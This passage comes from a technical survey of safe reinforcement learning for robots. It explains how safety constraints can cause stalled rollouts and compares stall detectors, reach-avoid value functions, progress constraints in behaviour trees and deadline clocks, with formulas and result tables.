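Pecqueux-Guézénec and colleagues measured the effect more directly. They first trained a safety policy to keep a system safe. They then trained a second policy to reach randomly chosen goals, with the safety policy taking over whenever the estimated danger was too high. In one task, a cart had to carry an upright pole to a given position on a track. The pole falls if the cart does nothing, so even a cart that makes no progress towards its target has to keep balancing the pole.

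The cart reached about 70% of its goals, compared with 98% for a learner that ignored safety. Pecqueux-Guézénec and colleagues explain that the safety policy kept the cart away from the ends of the track, and some goals lay close to them. The track ended 2.4 metres from the centre, and the goals extended to 2.16 metres. If the missed goals were all the outermost ones, the cart stayed roughly 0.9 metres from each end.

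The switching rule used an estimate of how many steps the safety policy would need, in the worst 10% of cases, to return the cart and pole to a steady position. When the safety policy took over once the estimate reached 30 steps, no run had any mistakes, but the cart reached very few goals. With a threshold of 70 steps, it reached more goals but made far more mistakes. The best compromise was to take over at 70 and hand back control at 30, but the worst run still had 27 mistakes, all while the safety policy was in control.

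The trade-off was much smaller in a second task, flying a drone to a point in a box. With a safety policy, the drone reached almost as many goals as it did without one, though the results varied more between runs. The size of the trade-off probably depends on how much of the task lies close to danger.

### When a constraint prevents stalls

A constraint can even help an agent explore. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) defines an agent as safe if, when recalled at a random moment, it can return home with at least a chosen probability.

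They tested this on grids whose squares have heights from 1 to 5. The agent can drop any distance but climb only one level at a time, and it can see a square's height only from an adjacent square. An agent without the constraint greedily sought unseen squares, dropped into a low area and got stuck. In randomly generated grids, agents with the constraint uncovered more of the grid on average.

In a larger test, a simulated rover explored a map covering 2 square kilometres of Mars for 15,000 steps. The table shows how much the rover reduced its uncertainty about the terrain, measured as entropy.

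| Required probability of return | Reduction in uncertainty |
|---|---|
| No requirement | 3,214 |
| 0.70 | 35,975 |
| 0.90 | 12,660 |
| 0.98 | 7,680 |

Without a safety requirement, the rover soon got stuck in a crater. This definition of safety counts getting stuck as a violation, so even the strictest requirement in the table more than doubled what the rover learned. But raising the required probability from 0.70 to 0.98 cut the amount learned by almost four-fifths, and at 1.0 the rover could not explore safely.

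In one of the small grids, moving east would uncover much more of the map, but one of the five possible heights of an unseen square would block the way back. An explorer required to be able to return with probability 1.0 did not go, while one with a lower requirement did. The agent can meet any requirement, including 1.0, by never leaving home, so the constraint guards against getting stranded but still allows a rollout that makes no progress.

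### Feasible zones that are too small

Caution can also make the task impossible before the robot starts. Yang, Zheng and Li (2026), in *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration*, say that safe exploration methods restrict the agent to a feasible zone. The zone's definition applies the usual notion of feasibility to state-action pairs and requires it to hold for every next state possible under the agent's model. They call an overly small zone "practically meaningless" because the agent can't accomplish any task inside it.

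In their view, filters built on hand-designed constraints, such as Dalal and colleagues' safety layer, usually make the zone unreasonably small. Recovery RL learns its zone from data and is more flexible, but it depends on how well the offline data cover the environment.

The size of the feasible zone depends on the accuracy of the model. Suppose a robot 50 centimetres wide has to make a delivery through a doorway 80 centimetres wide without touching the frame, which leaves 15 centimetres on each side. If its model allows for 20 centimetres of sideways drift, driving through might end in a collision, so the doorway lies outside the feasible zone. The robot can drive around the room safely indefinitely, but it can't make the delivery.

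Driving around the room can still help if it improves the model. If the data show that the drift is at most 5 centimetres, and the floor in the doorway is similar, the zone expands to include the doorway. Yang and colleagues turn this into a method that alternates between finding the largest zone the current model allows and using data from that zone to improve the model. They prove that the zone only grows and the uncertainty only shrinks, until neither can improve further. In tests on classic control tasks, the zone stopped growing within a few rounds, with no violations.

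The proof doesn't guarantee that the final zone contains the goal. To learn about the doorway from inside the room, the robot has to assume a limit on how much the floor's behaviour can change over a given distance. If that limit is loose, the model still allows for 20 centimetres of drift in the doorway however much the robot drives elsewhere, so the robot never leaves the room.

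## Detecting stalled rollouts from the value estimate

The value of a state should rise as a rollout approaches its goal and stay flat when the rollout stalls. UniIntervene, a method from Deng and colleagues, estimates this value at every step while a robot arm is learning. When the estimate stops rising, a second policy takes over and steers the arm towards a more promising state. A person can still step in, but should need to less often.

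### Learning a value that rises with progress

Deng and colleagues start by labelling recorded episodes. In a successful episode of $T$ steps, counted from zero, step $t$ gets the label

$$v_t = \frac{t}{T-1}$$

which rises evenly from 0 to 1. Every step of a failed episode gets 0. A small vision-language model, called the proxy value function, then learns to estimate progress from the camera images and the instruction. It has two output heads, and the lower of their estimates counts, which guards against overestimation.

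The training loss has four terms. The first pulls the value estimates towards the labels of successful episodes, and the second penalises any fall in value between consecutive steps of those episodes. The third enforces the Bellman equation, with a reward of 1 for success. The fourth has a small weight and lowers the values of states from failed episodes.

In held-out insertion episodes, the average estimate was 0.53 for successes and 0.09 for failures. For picking up an eggplant, it was 0.53 for successes and 0.24 for failures. The estimates can therefore distinguish successful episodes from failed ones, but detecting a stall also requires the small changes from step to step to be right.

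The labels themselves may cause errors here. Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking Task Progress Through Errors and Recovery*, warn that labels based on time can count elapsed time as progress. If a robot brings a memory module to its slot at step 20 and finishes at step 40, the label at the slot is 20/40 = 0.5. If the robot first hesitates for 20 steps and then does the same, the label at the slot is 40/60 = 0.67. The penalty on falling values has a similar flaw, because it treats dropping an object and picking it up again as no setback.

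The proxy value function scores only the current camera images. To score an action before the arm carries it out, a larger vision-language model predicts a compressed description of the next camera image, and a value head estimates the value of that predicted state. The value head is trained to match the proxy value of the actual next image.

### The stall score

Deng and colleagues add up how far the recent gains in value have fallen short of an expected gain. With their settings (a window of 8 steps, an expected gain of 0.005 per step and a discount of 0.9 for older steps), the score is

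$$R_t = (1 - V_t) \sum_{i=0}^{7} 0.9^i \,\big(0.005 - (V_{t-i} - V_{t-i-1})\big)$$

where $V_t$ is the proxy value at step $t$. If the value has been flat at 0.3, every shortfall is 0.005. The eight weights add up to 5.70, so $R_t$ = 0.7 × 5.70 × 0.005 = 0.020. The sigmoid function, $1/(1+e^{-x})$, turns this into 0.505, and the recovery policy takes over at 0.5 or above.

| Last eight changes in value | Current value | $R_t$ | After the sigmoid | Recovery? |
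|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3 | 0.020 | 0.505 | yes |
| None | 0.9 | 0.003 | 0.501 | yes |
| Gains of 0.01 | 0.3 | −0.020 | 0.495 | no |
| Losses of 0.01 | 0.3 | 0.060 | 0.515 | yes |
| Seven gains of 0.01, then a loss of 0.02 | 0.3 | 0.001 | 0.5003 | yes |

The sigmoid outputs for a complete standstill and for steady progress differ by only 0.01. While the robot is running, a network predicts $R_t$ from the recent values and the predicted next state. An error of just over 0.02 in that prediction would reverse the decision, whether the robot is stalled or making steady progress.

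The score is supposed to respond to sustained stagnation, not isolated drops, but it gives the latest change the largest weight. In the last row, a single drop therefore outweighs seven steps of good progress. One estimate that is 0.03 too low would have the same effect. A constant error does no harm because it cancels when one estimate is subtracted from the next. If a robot has been gaining 0.01 per step and then stops, the formula triggers after four flat steps, which is a short time for an arm to align a part.

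The factor $1 - V_t$ is meant to reduce the risk score $R_t$ near the end of the task. It shrinks the score but can't change its sign, and the sigmoid reaches 0.5 exactly when $R_t$ reaches zero. With an exact score, the factor therefore doesn't affect when the recovery policy takes over.

The expected gain also suits some tasks better than others. In a successful 42-step episode, the labels increase by an average of 0.024 per step, so the robot can slow to about a fifth of its normal speed before the score reaches the threshold. In a 95-step episode, it can slow only to about half its normal speed. A task that normally takes more than about 200 steps would trigger the recovery policy even when the robot was progressing normally.

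Deng and colleagues also describe a learned trigger. They search the recorded value sequences for eight-step windows with a sustained decline or a plateau, and for sudden drops from which the value doesn't soon recover. They then train a classifier on the steps they find. Before the search, they rescale each episode so that its lowest value is 0 and its highest is 1. If the value stays between 0.08 and 0.10 for a whole episode, a change of 0.01 covers half the rescaled range, so the plateau rule could miss a stall that lasts the whole episode.

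It isn't clear how the two triggers work together. The published algorithm uses the stall score, but a version without the score still had a working trigger, presumably the classifier.

### Choosing a state to return to

A low progress score doesn't indicate where the robot should go instead. Recovery RL's recovery policy moves the robot toward lower risk, but an arm holding a memory module next to its slot may already be at almost no risk. UniIntervene searches its memory of earlier rollouts for a goal.

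To build the memory, Deng and colleagues look for 8-step segments in which the rescaled value rose by at least 0.4. For folding a towel, the segments are 16 steps long and the value must rise by at least 0.5. Each entry pairs the state at the start of a segment with the better state at its end. The memory keeps 120 entries per task (240 for the towel), spread over different stages so that easy parts of the task don't dominate.

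When the trigger fires, the system finds the stored starting state most similar to the current one and takes the paired end state as its goal. The recovery policy, trained by imitating the recorded segments, then produces eight actions towards that goal. The robot adds the result to its training data so the main policy can learn from the recovery.

On the training rollouts, the retrieved goals were on average 0.34 to 0.56 higher in rescaled value than the current state. The stored starting states were also very similar to the current ones, but this is expected because the memory was built from the same data.

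This process does not measure danger. A robot moving quickly along the edge of a staircase towards its goal has a rising value estimate, so the stall score does not flag it. The person supervising the robot still has to watch for unsafe behaviour.

### Results on one robot arm

Deng and colleagues tested UniIntervene on five tasks with a single UR7e robot arm. They added it to HiL-SERL, a training method in which the robot learns from a human operator's corrections. They ran 20 evaluation episodes per task after training. The table gives the success rate, with the percentage of training steps under human control in brackets.

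| Task | Imitation only | HiL-SERL | HiL-SERL with failure prediction | HiL-SERL with UniIntervene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up an eggplant | 95% | 90% (28.7) | 85% (20.4) | 95% (10.0) |
| Insert a tube | 30% | 60% (30.2) | 60% (22.1) | 70% (15.8) |
| Insert a memory module | 10% | 85% (32.3) | 75% (27.9) | 95% (12.1) |
| Wipe a whiteboard | 65% | 85% (30.5) | 80% (21.9) | 90% (10.9) |
| Fold a towel | 70% | 85% (49.8) | 85% (30.9) | 90% (24.1) |
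| Average | 54% | 81% (34.3) | 77% (24.6) | 88% (14.6) |

The headline 8.6% improvement in success is relative. Success rose by 7 percentage points, from 81 out of 100 to 88, which is one or two extra successes per task and could easily be due to chance. Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan (2026) note in *FailBench* that the usual 20 to 30 real-world trials are too few to distinguish robot policies with statistical confidence.

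The reduction in human control is much more convincing. It ranged from 48% to 65% across the tasks, based on three training runs. But these figures measure only the steps under human control, so they don't show how often UniIntervene itself took over or how often it did so needlessly.

Deng and colleagues tested which parts matter by removing them one at a time and repeating two of the tasks, the eggplant and the memory module. F1 measures how well the trigger agrees with the labelled intervention points, where 1 is perfect agreement. The last row is HiL-SERL's average on the same two tasks.

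| Version | F1 | Success | Human control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full UniIntervene | 0.882 | 95% | 11.1% |
| Without predicting the next state | 0.878 | 90% | 15.8% |
| Without goals from memory | 0.882 | 85% | 16.1% |
| Without the stall score | 0.832 | 85% | 16.9% |
| Without value prediction | 0.845 | 85% | 18.7% |
| HiL-SERL alone | – | 87.5% | 30.5% |

Every part seems to help, but about 70% of the reduction in human control remained without the stall score, so much of the benefit must come from having some trigger and a competent recovery policy, and less from this formula. Removing the goals from memory left F1 unchanged but increased human control, so an accurate trigger isn't enough if the robot then recovers badly.

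The main limitation, which Deng and colleagues acknowledge, is that the whole method depends on the value function. If it is poorly calibrated, recovery starts too early or too late. It also selects the goals in memory and supplies the labels for the classifier, so an error in it can affect the timing, the goals and the labels. F1 may not reveal the error if the labels are wrong in the same way. Deng and colleagues add that recovery may be unreliable for failures missing from the memory, and that they tested only tabletop tasks on one type of robot.

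### Predicting failures instead of stalls

The comparison method that predicts failures is based on *Failure-Aware RL* (Li, Lei and colleagues, 2026), which aims to prevent failures that a person has to put right, such as a broken glass or a ball that has rolled out of reach. Its safety critic is a learned model that simulates the next few steps and adds up the predicted violations. If the total is too high, a recovery policy takes over, as in Recovery RL. The critic and the recovery policy are both trained on demonstrations beforehand and stay fixed while the robot learns.

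On three real tasks with a Franka robot arm, this cut failures by 73.1% over 50 training episodes per task. On four simulated tasks, the average reduction was 43.6%, which still left 879 to 3,393 episodes with failures per million steps. The simulated model predicted failures better than a critic like Recovery RL's. With the simpler critic, the robot had 92% more failures on a task that required hitting a ball into a goal.

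The reported 11.3% improvement on the real robot is less impressive. It is the increase in average return from before training to after, and by the same calculation the method without failure prediction improved by about 15%, though from a lower starting point. That method also finished ahead in one of the three tasks.

Deng and colleagues tested the original method with an image classifier in place of its simulated model, so their results don't show how the unmodified method would compare with UniIntervene. They found the classifier unreliable when failures were hard to see, with an F1 of 0.33 for the memory module and 0.25 for the towel. A memory module that is almost in place looks much like one that is fully seated, and success on that task was 10 percentage points lower than with HiL-SERL alone.

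A failure predictor lets harmless stalls continue, but it can still reduce human work. In Deng and colleagues' tests, the weaker version reduced human work on all five tasks.

### Asking for help when stuck

Some stalls begin with a mistake the agent can't undo, such as pushing an object off the table. *When to Ask for Help* (Xie, Tajwar and colleagues, 2022) trains a classifier to estimate whether the agent can still get back to its usual starting states. When the estimate falls below 0.5, the agent asks a person to reset the environment. The method, PAINT, also gives irreversible states a lower reward than any other state, so the agent learns to avoid them.

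The classifier needs labels, but a person doesn't have to judge every state. Once the object is on the floor, every later state is irreversible too, so the person only has to find when it fell. They start by judging the state in the middle of the recording. If it is still reversible, the object fell later, and they repeat the process on the second half. Otherwise they repeat it on the first half. A recording of 1,000 steps takes about ten judgements.

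In a simulated maze with trenches, PAINT needed about 3,260 labels for 200,000 states. In simulated tasks with a mug and a peg, it triggered 80 and 124 resets respectively, or roughly one every 25,000 steps. The classifier detects a form of stalling, since an agent that has fallen into a trench can keep moving inside it without getting out.

Neither the classifier nor Moldovan and Abbeel's requirement that an agent be able to return home can detect an arm that moves back and forth above the table. The labelling method wouldn't work for this either. A robot may make no progress from step 20 to step 60 and then finish the task, so an unproductive state in the middle of the recording doesn't show that the states after it are unproductive too.

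Xie and colleagues warn that the classifier can be wrong if irreversible states turn up only late in training, which may delay the next request for help. In the maze, it also classified harmless areas away from the route as irreversible. This happened to help because the agent explored less, but in a task with several good routes, the same error could rule out some of them. PAINT still needs thousands of labels, and Xie and colleagues tested it only in simulation.

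### Evidence from other progress monitors

Several groups have built monitors for trained robots, and their results support treating stalls as a separate problem. *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes erratic failures, where the robot keeps changing its plan, from failures where it acts consistently but makes no progress. In simulated tests where most failures were consistent ones, a check on the consistency of the robot's plans detected only 44% of failures. Adding a vision-language model that checked the video for progress raised this to 93%, but also raised the false alarm rate by 7 percentage points. With a real robot pushing a chair, the combination caught all 10 failures and raised one false alarm in 10 successes.

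Stalls also tend to last. Tao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoachSI*, collected 500 states from simulated kitchen tasks in which a robot had completed no new part of its task for 320 steps. When the same policy continued from these states, it made no progress in the next 320 steps in 97% of cases. The states all came from rollouts that eventually failed, which makes this figure higher than it would be for stalls in general. Telling the policy the correct next step raised the share of cases with progress from about 3% to about 13%.

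A monitor can also detect a stall by estimating how much of the task remains, without estimating value. Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Probes P²*, found that a linear function of a robot policy's internal activations can make this estimate. They trained the function only on successful runs and compared its estimates with the average pace of those runs. If successful runs take 100 steps on average, 40% of the task should remain at step 60. An estimate of 70% at that step means the robot is behind by 30% of the task.

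Given one failed run and one successful run, this monitor gave the failed one the higher score about 78% of the time, both in simulation and on real robots, compared with 50% for guessing. However, a robot that waits 30 steps for a person to pass stays 0.3 behind schedule even after it starts moving again. UniIntervene's score recovers from such a wait more quickly. After a long flat stretch, four gains of 0.01 are enough to bring it below the threshold.

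A stall detector can also compare the robot's progress with its own best so far. In *Body and Soul* (2026), a stall counter resets only when the robot gets at least 2 centimetres closer to its target than ever before, or when a vision-language model confirms that it has finished a stage. After 120 steps without a reset, the model reviews the situation and may give the policy a more specific instruction. Moving back and forth doesn't reset the counter, because returning to an earlier position doesn't bring the robot closer than its previous best. *Causal-History Test-Time Scaling for Failure Recovery in Autoregressive World-Action Models* (2026) combines a test for recent stagnation with a test for failing to beat the previous best, because a test over a short window can miss slow oscillations.

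All of these monitors need a good estimate of progress, which is difficult to get when objects are in contact. Navasardyan and colleagues tested 13 models that classify from a recording whether a robot succeeded. The best had a balanced accuracy of 0.77, where 0.5 is chance, and none exceeded 0.60 on assembly tasks that depend on contact. These models assessed finished attempts and had no training on the specific task, so UniIntervene's value function may do better, although inserting a memory module is also an assembly task that depends on contact.

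Remembering earlier steps can make progress estimates more accurate. Wang and colleagues recorded a robot scanning and storing medicine bottles, and marked the mistakes in the recordings so that the progress labels could fall and rise again. Their model predicts several possible levels of progress and picks the plausible one closest to its previous estimate. This reduced its average error from 0.060 to 0.033 on a scale from 0 to 1. It did not help on a parcel task whose test data contained almost no mistakes. All the recorded episodes ended in success, so the tests cover setbacks and recovery but not permanent stalls.

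False alarms can do harm if they trigger an intervention. Tao and colleagues also let a vision-language model choose the policy's instruction throughout each task, whether or not the robot had stalled. The robot then completed 28.7% of the episodes it had failed on its own, but its overall success rate fell from 47.4% to 41.9%. It must therefore have failed about 43% of the episodes it had previously completed. Some of those failures would have happened by chance, but the overall drop suggests that constant guidance disrupted rollouts that were going well.

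## Writing progress into the constraint

A stall detector such as UniIntervene's leaves the safety constraint unchanged and adds a second system to detect lack of progress. The alternative is to change the requirement so that a stalled rollout violates it. *Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (Hsu, Rubies-Royo and colleagues, 2021) trains an agent to estimate whether it can reach its goal without failing first. A robot at rest far from its goal is safe but doesn't meet this requirement.

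### One number for reaching and avoiding

The method needs two measurements of each state. The target margin $l(s)$ is positive until the agent is at its goal, and the failure margin $g(s)$ is positive only if the agent has failed. For a robot delivering a parcel past a staircase, $l$ could be its distance from the goal area, and $g$ the distance by which it has crossed the edge of the stairs (negative while it is still on the landing). The score of a rollout is

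$$\min_{\tau}\; \max\Big\{\, l(s_\tau),\; \max_{\kappa \le \tau}\, g(s_\kappa) \Big\}$$

For each time $\tau$, the formula takes the larger of the target margin at that time and the highest failure margin so far. The score is the lowest of these values over all times. It is zero or negative only if the robot is at its goal at some point and hasn't failed before then.

| Rollout | Target margin at each step (m) | Failure margin at each step (m) | Score |
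|---|---|---|---|
| Passes the stairs safely | 2.5, 1.5, 0.5, −0.5 | −1, −0.3, −0.6, −1 | −0.3 |
| Goes 20 cm over the edge | 2.5, 1.5, 0.5, −0.5 | −1, 0.2, −0.6, −1 | 0.2 |
| Stands still | 2.5, 2.5, 2.5, 2.5 | −1, −1, −1, −1 | 2.5 |

The value $V(s)$ is the lowest score the agent can achieve from state $s$. To turn it into a recursion, Hsu and colleagues separate the first step from the rest. If the rollout counts as finished now, its score is $\max\{l(s), g(s)\}$. If it continues to a next state $s'$, the score is $\max\{g(s), V(s')\}$, because a failure now would still count later. The agent takes the lower of the two, which simplifies to

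$$V(s) = \max\Big\{ g(s),\; \min\big\{ l(s),\; \min_a V(s') \big\} \Big\}$$

The requirement no longer applies once the robot reaches the goal. A robot that delivers its parcel and then falls down the stairs still satisfies the requirement, so the designer has to define the goal as somewhere the robot can safely stay.

### Why the recursion needs a discount

This recursion doesn't determine a unique value for waiting. In the crossing without random falls, let $l$ be −1 at the goal and 1 elsewhere, and let $g$ be 1 in the pit and −1 elsewhere. Waiting leads back to the same state, so its value must satisfy $V = \max\{-1, \min\{1, V\}\}$, which is true of every number from −1 to 1. If the initial estimate happens to be −1, which means success, waiting will never correct it.

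Hsu and colleagues add a discount, which they interpret as the probability that the episode continues:

$$V_\gamma(s) = (1-\gamma)\max\{l(s), g(s)\} + \gamma \max\Big\{ g(s),\; \min\big\{ l(s),\; \min_a V_\gamma(s') \big\} \Big\}$$

For waiting, this becomes $V = (1-\gamma) + \gamma V$, whose only solution is 1, a failure. In general, the discount makes the recursion a contraction, which means each update brings any two sets of estimates closer together, so repeated updates lead to the same answer from any starting estimates.

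The discount also makes the method pessimistic about distant goals. With the same margins, a state $n$ safe steps from the goal has the value $1 - 2\gamma^n$. At $\gamma = 0.9$ this is negative only up to six steps away, so the method classifies a goal seven steps away as out of reach. At $\gamma = 0.99$ the limit is 68 steps. Hsu and colleagues found that starting with a discount as high as 0.99 made learning extremely slow, so in some tasks they raised it gradually from 0.8.

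*Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function* (El-Hajj, Solanki and colleagues, 2026) avoids this pessimism for the simpler problem of reaching a target. It multiplies the margin itself by the discount, which shrinks the value of a distant target without changing its sign. However, with no time limit, an unreachable target has a value of zero and a very distant one has a value close to zero, so a learned estimate could still confuse them.

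### What the guarantee covers

Hsu and colleagues prove that, for any discount below 1, the agent can reach the goal safely from every state with a value of zero or less. As the discount approaches 1, the method identifies more of the states from which this is possible. They also prove that Q-learning, which updates a table of action values from experience, converges to the discounted solution.

The proof assumes a finite number of states and actions, predictable transitions and an agent that keeps trying every action indefinitely. Some of those actions lead to failure, so the guarantee applies to the finished table and not to the trials that produced it.

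Neural networks have no such guarantee. Hsu and colleagues measured how often a network predicted success from a state where its own policy then failed. This false-success rate was 6.6% and 7.9% for two simulated cars with different turning rates, 20% for a lunar lander, and 23.3% for a game in which one car tries to reach a target before another catches it.

To fix this, they simulate the learned policy from the state in question and use the outcome instead of the network's prediction. If the simulator is accurate, the false-success rate is zero by construction. The same check can shield another policy by allowing an action only if the reach-avoid policy could still finish the task safely afterwards.

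The method also needs less tuning than a sum of rewards and penalties. In one test, a moving point had to steer around two thin obstacles. Agents trained on summed costs still hit the obstacles in the middle of the area, while the reach-avoid agent got nearly all starting positions right.

### The crossing with random falls

The real crossing has random falls, which this theory doesn't cover. *Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (Pan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) instead requires the probability of reaching the goal without failing to be at least $p$. The table uses $p = 0.95$, and its last two rows show what happens if the agent learns this probability with a discount.

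| | Wait | Bridge | Detour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of reaching the goal | 0 | 0.9 | 0.98 |
| Meets the requirement | no | no | yes |
| Estimate with a discount of 0.99 | 0 | 0.891 | 0.960 |
| Estimate with a discount of 0.9 | 0 | 0.81 | 0.794 |

Waiting passed every safety test in the earlier sections but does worst when the constraint includes progress. A policy that mixes waiting with the detour can wait in at most 3% of runs.

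At a discount of 0.9, however, the detour fails too, and ranks below the bridge because it takes longer. Pan and colleagues correct for this by dividing the estimate by the average discount over successful runs. This restores the detour's estimate to 0.98, but the corrected figure is no longer guaranteed to be a lower bound on the true probability.

The experiments used simulated robots that have to reach a goal at the lowest cost. With $p = 0$, a hopping robot kept its cost minimal by hardly moving, and it rarely reached the goal. With $p$ between 0.1 and 0.7, it reached the goal at a high rate for a moderate extra cost. From 0.8 upwards, the cost rose sharply with little further gain, because random noise in the robot's actions made the last few percentage points of success much harder to achieve.

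Even with this requirement, the agent still has to find the goal. The hopping robot reached it in 32% of runs when the learning signal came only from the goal, and in 94% when the signal also varied elsewhere.

### Progress constraints in behaviour trees

Long tasks have intermediate steps that an agent can complete and then undo. *Progress Constraints for Reinforcement Learning in Behavior Trees* (Rietz, Kartašev and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem in behaviour trees, which engineers use to switch a robot between controllers. At each step, the tree checks a list of conditions in a fixed order and runs the matching controller. In the paper's simulated warehouse, a robot moves to an item, grasps it, carries it to a destination and places it there, while avoiding a forklift. If the robot drops the item on the way, the condition "have item" becomes false and the tree returns to grasping.

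Training each controller separately can produce endless loops. In a simpler two-dimensional task, one controller moved a point towards a goal above an unsafe area, and a second moved it out of that area whenever it entered. The first controller moved the point up into the area, the second moved it back down, and the cycle repeated.

A progress constraint forbids a controller from returning the robot to an earlier stage. The controller can stay in its own stage or move on to a later one. To enforce this, Rietz and colleagues train a feasibility estimator with a recursion like Hsu and colleagues', but with only the avoiding part and the opposite sign. If $l(s)$ is positive in the permitted stages, the estimate is

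$$Q(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\,l(s) + \gamma \min\big\{ l(s),\; \max_{a'} Q(s',a') \big\}$$

and the controller may choose only actions with an estimate of at least zero.

The two-dimensional task shows why the estimator has to predict future violations. A slope borders the unsafe area, and once the point is on the slope, its actions have no effect and it slides into the unsafe area. Stepping onto the slope is not itself a violation, so a mask that blocked only immediate violations would allow it. The estimator learns that the step inevitably leads to a violation, so it blocks the step.

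As with SQRL's critic, a lower discount factor shortens the estimator's horizon. If permitted states score 1 and others −1, then at $\gamma = 0.9$ the estimator would allow the step onto a slope that takes seven steps to slide down. Discounting makes the estimator miss dangers like this one, whereas it makes the reach-avoid agent miss opportunities.

In that task, the constrained agent learned in about 100,000 steps without any violations. An agent that was instead penalised for undoing progress needed about a million steps. The table shows the results of 1,000 warehouse episodes.

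| Training | Success | Timeout | Failure | Episodes with a lost item | Episodes too close to the forklift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 78% | 3% | 19% | 54.6% | 37.7% |
| No constraint, mask added afterwards | 44% | 31% | 25% | 0.2% | 34.4% |
| Penalty | 83% | 1% | 16% | 13.8% | 43.5% |
| Penalty, mask added afterwards | 82% | 1% | 17% | 1.1% | 27.3% |
| Mask during training | 93% | 0% | 7% | 0% | 19.3% |

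The mask also cut the training needed to learn to place items from about 22 million steps to about 13 million, because the controller no longer had to try out ways of dropping them. The estimator for the forklift needed 5 million recorded steps from an unconstrained robot, compared with 100 million for training the controller. This estimator was much less reliable than the one for the item, probably because the forklift moves in ways that the robot can't predict or control. Rietz and colleagues acknowledge that data from ordinary exploration may not be enough to train these estimators well.

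Adding the mask to controllers after training almost eliminated lost items, but timeouts rose from 3% to 31%. Rietz and colleagues suggest that a controller might have learned to place items by dropping them from too high. When the mask blocks the drop, the controller has no other way to finish and runs out of time.

### Preventing backward steps does not force forward ones

The mask can have this effect because it enforces only one of the two conditions in the theorem that Rietz and colleagues rely on. Under that theorem, a behaviour tree completes its task if no controller returns to an earlier stage and every controller leaves its own stage within a finite time. The progress constraint covers the first condition. A robot that grasps its item and then stands still for ever satisfies this constraint, so forward movement still depends on the reward.

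Hsu and colleagues' shield has a similar gap. A policy that always waits fails the reach-avoid requirement, but the shield checks one action at a time and allows a wait if the agent can still reach the goal afterwards. It can therefore approve waiting at every step.

### Adding a clock

A clock closes this gap because waiting uses up time the agent can't get back. Hoshino and Nakahira (2026), in *Physics-informed Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Reach-Avoid Analysis*, add the remaining time to the state, much as Sootla and colleagues add the remaining safety budget. A run stops changing once it reaches the goal or fails, and it earns a reward of 1 if it is at the goal when time runs out. The expected total reward therefore equals the probability of reaching the goal by the deadline without failing. Ordinary learning algorithms can estimate this probability without a discount because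 the time is limited.

Suppose the agent in the crossing can reconsider after each step it waits. The table shows its chance of success for each choice if it acts optimally afterwards.

| Steps left | Wait one step | Bridge | Detour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.98 | 0.9 | 0.98 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.98 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |

If the required probability is 0.95, the agent may wait with three steps left but must start the detour with two left. The same rule would let a delivery robot pause for someone in a doorway as long as it still had time to arrive.

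When the time runs out, the robot has either arrived or is late, so a designer can give late states a cost of 1, the same as the pit. The deadline is then an ordinary state constraint, and a safety critic can learn the probability of violating it. The critic's discount would have to be much closer to 1 than SQRL's. Otherwise, until the last few steps, the critic would accept actions that make the robot late.

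The policy needs the clock as an input too. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* points out that without it, the agent cannot distinguish two states that differ only in their remaining time. Some tasks have several deadlines, such as a time by which a taxi must pick up its passenger. *About Time* (2025) expresses these deadlines by adding clocks to a formal description of the task.

### Badly chosen deadlines

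A loose deadline still allows long stalls, while one that is too tight can leave the agent little freedom to do anything except meet it. In Lin, Koochakzadeh and colleagues (2023), *Reinforcement Learning Under Probabilistic Spatio-Temporal Constraints with Time Windows*, a simulated robot on a 6-by-6 grid had to collect a package within 8 steps, make two deliveries and return to base, all within 35 steps. It could also earn rewards by visiting certain squares. The algorithm works backwards from the deadlines to find the worst-case probability of meeting them from each state, and removes actions that might lead to a state where this probability is too low. If no action remains, the robot follows a fallback policy that directs it towards the deliveries.

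This keeps the probability of success above the required level in every training episode, which Hsu and colleagues' method isn't designed to do. But the designer has to supply upper and lower limits on the transition probabilities in advance, and those limits have to show that the task is achievable from the start.

In one example, the fallback policy took over at step 4 because the robot would otherwise have missed the pickup. It stayed in control until the robot finished the task, so the robot never learned to visit the most rewarding location. Changing the required probability made no significant difference, because the deadline left so little choice. Lin and colleagues then split the task at its intermediate deadlines and returned control to the learner after each part. The robot could then collect more reward, although raising the required probability reduced the amount.

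### What the designer has to supply

All of these methods need a description of success that a program can check. That is easy for a position on a map but hard for a neatly folded towel, which is why UniIntervene learns its measure of progress from recorded episodes. A behaviour tree also needs the right subtasks in the right order, and a mistake in either becomes a constraint. Suppose a robot has picked up a box awkwardly and should put it down to get a better grip. Under the progress constraint, putting the box down counts as undoing a completed step, so the mask forbids it unless the designer foresaw the situation and gave it its own stage.

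A reach-avoid requirement handles such detours better because it depends on whether the robot eventually reaches its goal. Moving away for a while does not by itself violate the requirement, whereas a detector that responds to falling value estimates might intervene.

A requirement to succeed can also conflict with a limit on risk. If the crossing has a risk budget of 0.01, the agent can take the detour in at most half its runs, so it reaches the goal in at most 49% of them. No policy can meet that budget and also succeed with probability 0.95, so the designer has to decide which requirement to relax.

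When the required probability of success is out of reach, Pan and colleagues' agent and Lin and colleagues' fallback policy both try to make success as likely as possible. With one step left in the crossing, that means taking the bridge. A late arrival and a fall into the pit both count equally as failure, so an agent that would otherwise be late can risk a fall without lowering its probability of success. A separate limit on falls would prevent this.

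Another option is to accept a safe ending as an alternative to success. *Extending and Unifying the Fundamental Tasks of Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Hirsch, Sharpless and colleagues, 2026) defines a task that the agent completes either by reaching its target in time or by being in a specified set of states when time runs out, provided it stays within its constraints until then. For instance, a delivery robot could return to its charging station when it can't reach its destination safely. But if it starts at the charging station, it can meet the requirement by never leaving.
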